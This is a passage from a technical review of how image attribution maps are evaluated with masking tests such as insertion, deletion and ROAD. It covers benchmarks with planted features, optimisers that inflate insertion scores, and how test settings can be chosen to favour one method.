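|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Integrated Gradients (absolute) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| VGG16, RISE | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| ViT-B/16, Integrated Gradients (absolute) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| ViT-B/16, RISE | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

On both networks, Integrated Gradients does best on the first two tests and RISE does best on the third. Unfamiliar images can't easily explain this, because the networks had trained on incomplete birds. Part of the reason may be that RISE's maps are coarse and the parts are small, which makes it harder to mark the right set of parts. The tests also measure different things, as in the four-patch model. Here those are how well a method finds the important parts and how well it ranks them, so better fills won't make all the tests agree.

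Single deletion can't show which method is right, because its "ground truth" is itself the result of a masking test. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single deletion assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. Real networks needn't work this way, and training on these birds does little to encourage it. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are species, so a few parts can be enough to identify a bird, and removing one of the others may have little effect.

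A later benchmark, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), also uses single deletion with matched training and test images. It does not use step-by-step deletion to compare networks because the resulting scores depend on each network's confidence.

### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built a network that finds the most common of four colours in an image. It starts by checking whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

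$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

This is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting two such checks gives a detector for one exact number, and three of these detect one exact colour $(R,G,B)$:

$$I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big)$$

Later layers count the pixels of each colour. Every pixel of the winning colour is equally strong evidence for the answer, every pixel of another colour is evidence against it, and the background has no effect.

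To imitate a trained network's response to unfamiliar images, the researchers added channels that respond to any colour not in the design and connected them at random to the counting layers. The background is dark grey (20, 20, 20), so masking with the usual black fill activates these channels.

They then ranked eight attribution methods by how well they matched the known answer and by three masking tests. The table gives the correlations between the rankings. The published correlations don't match those calculated from the rankings printed in the paper, so the table includes both.

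| Test | With extra channels, published | Recomputed | Without, published | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | −0.36 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-*n* | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

Either way, all three tests match the known answer better without the extra channels. But the two conditions also use different answer keys. The first covers only evidence for the class, while the second includes evidence against it. The paper's appendix also describes the second network as still having the extra channels, which contradicts the main text. The experiment supports the view that unfamiliar fills can mislead these tests, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

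In a simpler design, with white pixels on a black background and a black fill, the correlations were 0.94 for insertion, 0.98 for deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-*n*. The network's output was the number of white pixels modulo 30, so removing 30 of them would leave it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore adapted the tests to remove one pixel at a time and count the steps that changed the output. The high correlations are less impressive than they look, because this amounts to counting the white pixels removed, which is almost the same as checking the attribution directly against the known answer.

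In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea of unit tests from software engineering. Each of their networks isolates one behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another or a logical OR, so a failure points to a specific weakness. Most of the networks process tables of numbers. The correct attributions were derived by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero, so a masking test that uses the same value would be partly circular. For arbitrary logical formulas, they have no correct attributions to compare against and use infidelity by default, although infidelity is one of the measures that need calibrating.

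The unit tests also exposed a fault in Captum, a popular attribution library. Its version of DeepLIFT had an error score of 62.9 on a network where the correct procedure scored zero. Calibrating a masking test can likewise catch mistakes in the test's code.

### Is the answer key right?

A trained network may not use the planted feature as intended. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. It classified both correctly from the edge objects alone but only one from the central objects, so it would have been wrong to count the central objects among the features an attribution should identify. The problem also occurs in larger datasets. Zhou and colleagues retested a benchmark of dog and bird images in which the network was supposed to rely on the backgrounds, and found that a network could reach high accuracy from the animals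 alone.

To deal with this problem in their benchmarks, Yang and Kim remove the feature and measure the accuracy, Zhou and colleagues randomise the labels, and Zhang and colleagues set the weights themselves. Randomised labels give the best guarantee for a trained network, but they don't show which part of a watermark the network uses. If it uses only one letter, a map that marks just that letter is more accurate than one that marks the whole watermark.

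The other main objection is that results on simple models may not carry over to large ones trained on real photographs. Li and colleagues put square watermarks on CIFAR-100 images and designed an attribution method that favoured squares. In the ROAD test, it was the best of four methods on the watermarked images and the worst on the ordinary ones. Both results may be correct, since favouring squares helps only when the model's evidence is square. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against assuming that a ranking of attribution methods on data with planted evidence will hold on other data, but it provides little evidence about whether ROAD itself works on photographs.

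Yang and Kim reply that a method that fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones. That is often reasonable, but Lee and colleagues found an exception on the task with cancelling features, where Integrated Gradients had an average error of 0.175 on hand-built networks and 0.060 on trained ones. They suspect that the hand-built networks concentrate the cancellation in a few units, where it reduces the gradient to zero, while trained networks spread it out. They accept that results on hand-built networks may not apply to real networks, which is partly why they include trained versions.

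Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic backgrounds and textures, found that these hardly affected their results, and left them out. They still recommend using natural photographs alongside the artificial birds. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their networks can show that an attribution method is unreliable, since passing their test doesn't show that a method works in general. They also note that they haven't covered transformers.

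Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on networks guaranteed to use known features before analysing the real network. For a masking test, these networks should have the same architecture as the real one and train on similar images, and the planted feature should be about as large as the regions under test. It also helps to plant two copies of the feature in some images, with either copy enough for the prediction, because a test that works with one copy may fail when the evidence is redundant.

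## High scores from maps that mislead

A test that identifies good maps in calibration can still fail on a map built specifically to pass it. Most attribution methods start from an idea of what makes a pixel important and are tested by masking afterwards, but a developer can also search directly for the map with the best score. Zhang and McMillan did this for insertion to see what earns a high score. Their maps scored far higher than those from any existing method they tested, but largely because they made the network reach its answer in a different way.

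### Searching for the best insertion score

Their optimiser, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), finds five masks for each image, which keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of it. Each mask $\alpha$ has a number for every pixel, from 0 (fully replaced) to 1 (fully kept). The optimiser does the following:

1. Adjust the 10% mask for 100 steps to raise the predicted class's logit.
2. Do the same for the 30% mask, which can add to the 10% mask but can't remove anything from it.
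3. Continue in the same way up to 90%.
4. Average the five masks into one map, and run an ordinary insertion test on its ranking.

For each mask, it minimises

$$-f_c\big(\alpha\odot x+(1-\alpha)\odot r\big)+\beta\,\Big|\sum_p\alpha_p-aN\Big|$$

where $f_c$ is the logit, $x$ the image, $r$ the fill, $a$ the share of the $N$ pixels to keep, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty for keeping too much or too little.

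On ImageNet, these optimised maps had an average insertion area of 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best existing method. The maps also looked fragmented. In a check on 100 images, the largest connected piece held only 2.4% of the top-ranked pixels on average.

### Removing the channels behind the original prediction

A high insertion score might mean that the optimiser had found the few pixels that really matter. Zhang and McMillan therefore tested whether the score depended on the channels that the network had used for the original photograph:

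1. On the original photograph, find the channel whose removal lowers the class probability most. They used the last layer of channels before the classification layers (512 channels in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet50).
2. Leave that channel off, find the next most damaging one, and continue until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less.
3. Repeat the insertion test with all of these channels set to zero.
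4. Divide the new insertion area by the original one.

The result, $\rho$, is the share of the insertion score that remains. The unmasked photograph keeps at most half of its probability, so a map that relies on the same channels should keep roughly half of its score or less. For eight existing methods, $\rho$ was 0.36 to 0.42 on VGG16 and 0.38 to 0.46 on ResNet50. For the unconstrained EQO maps, it was 0.793 and 0.822.

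As a control, the researchers switched off the same number of randomly chosen channels in VGG16. Every method then kept at least about 99% of its score, so the number of missing channels can't explain the losses. The optimised maps also kept the largest share of their score in all nine combinations of three layers and three stopping points.

A small extension of the four-patch model shows how such a map can arise. Suppose the network has another unit, $H$, which outputs 1 when the sky (D) is visible and both ears (A and B) are masked, and 0 otherwise:

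$$s=0.1+0.6\cdot\max(A,B)+0.2\cdot C+0.7\cdot H$$

On the full image $H$ is 0, so the sky still has no effect on the prediction. But on a partly masked image, the sky can raise the score more than an ear does. These are the results for a sensible order and one that puts the sky first:

| Order | Insertion area | Area with the ear unit off | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.30 |
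| D, C, A, B | 0.80 | 0.575 | 0.72 |

The misleading order has the highest possible insertion area, and its deletion area of 0.70 is slightly better than the sensible order's 0.725, so neither metric exposes it. Switching off the ear unit does, because much of the misleading order's score comes from that unit, which is inactive on the full image.

In real networks, $\rho$ can exaggerate how much of the evidence comes from other channels, because it is computed from probabilities. Suppose an optimised image gives the class a lead of 13 logits over its only rival, and 10 of them come from the original channels. Without those channels the lead is 3, which still gives a probability of 0.95, so $\rho$ is 0.95 even though the original channels supplied most of the lead. Computing the ratio from logits as well would show how large the exaggeration is.

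In a separate test, Zhang and McMillan used the optimiser to search for masks that would make each network classify an entirely black image as each of the other 999 ImageNet classes. The optimiser could only blend the black with the mean colour, yet it succeeded in 92.8% to 100% of trials, depending on the network. A black image contains no evidence for a goldfish, so the optimiser must have created a pattern with the mask itself. This test uses the soft masks, which can contain shades of grey, while the insertion test uses only the final ranking. It therefore shows that the optimiser can create such patterns, but not how much of the 0.729 score comes from them.

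### Filtering the optimiser's gradients

Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, filters the gradients before each optimisation step without changing the network. The strict version, Value Matching (VM), sets to zero any part of the gradient that would push an activation further from its value on the original photograph. A looser version, IBM, only stops the optimiser from activating units that were inactive on the original, and a third, AVM, only stops it from lowering activations below their original values.

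| Map | Insertion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | $\rho$, VGG16 | $\rho$, ResNet50 | Black-image success, VGG16 | Black-image success, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.563 | 0.388 | 0.433 | – | – |
| EQO, no filter | 0.729 | 0.849 | 0.793 | 0.822 | 94.7% | 97.1% |
| EQO with VM | 0.512 | 0.590 | 0.360 | 0.422 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| EQO with IBM | 0.566 | 0.626 | 0.423 | 0.458 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
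| EQO with AVM | 0.557 | 0.601 | 0.424 | 0.413 | 95.2% | 0.1% |

VM loses most of the insertion advantage and shows neither warning sign. IBM keeps more of the advantage with only a small rise in $\rho$. One check isn't enough, because AVM has an ordinary $\rho$ on VGG16 but can still produce almost any class from a black image.

The filtered maps also keep the activations closer to their original values, but this is weak evidence because the filter enforces it. A large shift in the activations also doesn't prove that a map is exploiting the network. On VGG16, the insertion images for Integrated Gradients changed the direction of the activations more than those for unfiltered EQO, yet Integrated Gradients had a $\rho$ of only 0.357.

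The channel test worked less well on a transformer, DeiT-Small, where the researchers masked the tokens of important image patches instead of channels. Unfiltered EQO kept 45.3% of its score and the VM version 39.7%, but two existing methods, AttnLRP and SLOC, kept 46.7% and 46.2%. This is possibly because masking tokens removes parts of the image, so it reveals less about which internal route the network uses. The black-image test still separated the two EQO versions, with success rates of 99.5% and 0.1%.

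Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that every insertion step changes the network's activations, even for a good map, and that no value of $\rho$ marks the point where a map becomes misleading. The ratio can therefore rank methods but can't certify one. Setting channels to zero can create an unnatural internal state, while setting them to their mean sometimes gave ratios above 1. The researchers demonstrated the problem only for insertion with zero, blurred and plain-coloured fills, and they think ROAD's fill or slight adversarial changes might reduce it.

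### The case for optimising the score

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why, if a score measures an explanation's quality, we shouldn't just search for the explanation that scores best. They tried this on a sentiment classifier, using a search that ranks one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings. Its explanations scored 0.720 on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method. Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence that the search exploited the model, and its explanations were competitive in tests with known answers.

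This is a good reason not to assume that every optimised explanation is misleading. But the sentences averaged 19 words, while a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, so an optimiser has far more room to create patterns in a photograph.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) make the same case for images in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They argue that if insertion and deletion areas measure something desirable, optimising them directly is a principled way to make a map. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network on 10,000 images to predict a pixel ranking from the classifier's activations. During training, it keeps the top $k$ pixels for random $k$, replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and rewards rankings that preserve the probability of the predicted class.

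Ra-NEM's insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494 across four ImageNet classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE. Ra-NEM ranked first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.395 and RISE scored 0.532.

Training and testing with the same fills could have inflated these results, but one of the paper's experiments suggests it made little difference. On ConvNeXt, a version trained only with noise scored 0.465 when tested with blur and zeros, almost the same as the 0.468 for the version trained with all three. Ra-NEM also had to replace only 16.8% of an image on average to change ResNet50's prediction, compared with 24.2% for RISE. Ra-NEM may exploit the classifier less than EQO does, because it predicts each map in one pass and can't search every image for a pattern that works. But Møller and colleagues did not test whether Ra-NEM's score depends on the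 channels that produced the original prediction.

They also prove that if the best set of $n$ pixels always lies inside the best set of $n+1$, the ranking with the highest insertion area gives the best set of pixels at every size. The extended four-patch model meets this condition, since D is the best single patch, C and D are the best pair, and A, C and D are among the best sets of three. The theorem applies, but the best ranking still starts with the irrelevant sky. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary deletion, because their deletion formula removes the least relevant pixels first.

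In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) had already trained a similar network on both deletion and insertion. During training, they ranked regions instead of single pixels and varied the grid that defined them, partly to discourage pixel-level shortcuts. This makes tiny patterns harder to exploit, but a whole region can still act like the sky patch.

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) go further in *DeepFaith*, claiming that a single map can be optimal on ten faithfulness measures at once. Their proof assumes a map exists whose summed attributions fit the measured drops as well as possible for every collection of feature sets. In such a map, a set with a higher sum must cause at least as large a drop. The original four-patch model has no such map. Removing C does more damage than removing B, so C needs a higher value than B. But removing A and B does more damage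 than removing A and C, so B needs a higher value than C.

DeepFaith generates maps with existing methods, discards those that do poorly on any of the ten measures, and trains a network to imitate the rest. It then gradually shifts the training towards the theoretical target. The network had the best or joint best average rank on all 12 tasks. However, the ranks were based on the same ten measures used to select its training maps, so they provide little evidence about whether the maps are faithful in any other sense.

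The theoretical target also performed badly without imitation. On retinal scans classified by DeiT, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.830 with the target alone, 0.463 with imitation alone and 0.356 with both. Guo and colleagues attribute the target's poor score to training that failed to converge. The results for ImageNet with DeiT are hard to check because the detailed figures are an exact copy of those for retinal scans with EfficientNet.

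### When the score is only a proxy

Direct optimisation makes sense when the score measures exactly what the user wants to know. For example, a user may want to know which pixels, shown on a grey background, are enough for the network to classify an image as "dog". Insertion with a grey fill measures this directly, so the best-scoring map is the best answer. Trędowicz and colleagues optimise masks that reach an insertion area of 0.822 on a small vision transformer, but they call these masks compact sufficient explanations and warn against reading them as importance maps in the usual sense.

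The score is only a proxy for how faithfully a map shows what the network relied on in the original photograph. A high score may be reasonable evidence of a faithful map if the method doesn't aim for the score. It is weaker evidence if an optimiser produced the map, because optimisation can favour any map that scores well, including those that exploit the network's response to masking. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) relates this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A score that was valid for earlier methods can lose its validity when developers design new ones to raise it.

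One of Zhou and Shah's own observations supports this answer to their question. They point out that for any attribution method, someone can write a test that ranks it first, for example by measuring how close other maps are to its own. Ranking first on a test that a method was built for is therefore weak evidence unless there is a separate reason to trust the test.

A developer can also inflate a score by changing the model instead of the map. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds code to text classifiers that makes them behave differently on masked inputs. This gives nearly optimal faithfulness scores without improving the explanations.

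### Choosing settings that favour a method

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how far a developer could change which attribution method scored best by optimising only the test's settings. They used deletion tests to compare LRP, the plain gradient and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP). They allowed 18 combinations of common settings: three step sizes, three fills (two kinds of noise and a blur), and attributions with or without normalisation.

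On handwritten digits, changing only the fill from uniform noise to blur moved LRP from last place to first. The researchers then searched for the settings that most favoured each method. On small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three win (lower is better):

| Settings | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
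| Chosen to favour the gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Some of these wins are narrow, but readers couldn't tell that from a published table showing only the winning settings. Manipulation was harder on ImageNet, where the gradient came first under the starting settings and all three chosen ones. Even there, the choice of settings could shrink its lead over KernelSHAP from about 3% to less than 1%. That comparison used only 100 images.

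Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks, which makes unfavourable results harder to hide. On ImageNet, the gradient had the worst average rank of the three methods, although it came first in all four comparisons in the paper's tables. But averaging requires much more computation, and the experimenter still has to decide which settings are reasonable. It also gives a bad fill as much weight as a good one, so several similar bad fills can outweigh one that works.

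### Which safeguards help

Fixing the settings in advance, as Kakati and Puhan did, prevents developers from choosing favourable ones after seeing the results, but it doesn't stop them from optimising a map for the test if the settings are already public.

Judging a map with a different fill from the one used to make it is sensible, but it isn't enough if the two fills are similar. In Zhang and McMillan's main experiment, the optimiser used random plain colours and the test used zeros, yet the map still scored 0.729 on VGG16. When both used zeros, on a smaller set of 500 images, it scored 0.682. A different kind of fill, such as ROAD's, should be a stronger check, and Trędowicz and colleagues also use ROAD's to judge their masks. *BEE* (2024) instead tunes the fill to the test. It learns which replacement values give the best score on each measure separately, so its result on one measure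 is poor evidence of how it would do on another.

Running several tests helps if the report keeps their results separate. The unfiltered EQO maps had the worst deletion areas of all the methods on ImageNet, at 0.185 for VGG16 and 0.207 for ResNet50. A combined score would have hidden this warning on VGG16, where insertion minus deletion is 0.544 for the EQO maps, compared with 0.386 for the best existing method.

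The tests should also have different weaknesses. DeepFaith's ten measures all depend on how the model responds to altered inputs, so a map that exploits those responses may score well on several of them. A channel test adds more information than an eleventh measure of this kind, and a black-image test is useful for methods that optimise masks. At least one test should play no part in developing the method, because developers could optimise $\rho$ too.

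Sarpong and Commey point out that a network trained to predict masks is an additional model that must itself be validated. Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM five times for ResNet50 and got similar scores, from 0.581 to 0.602. The five networks could still have marked different pixels, so the maps themselves should be compared as well.
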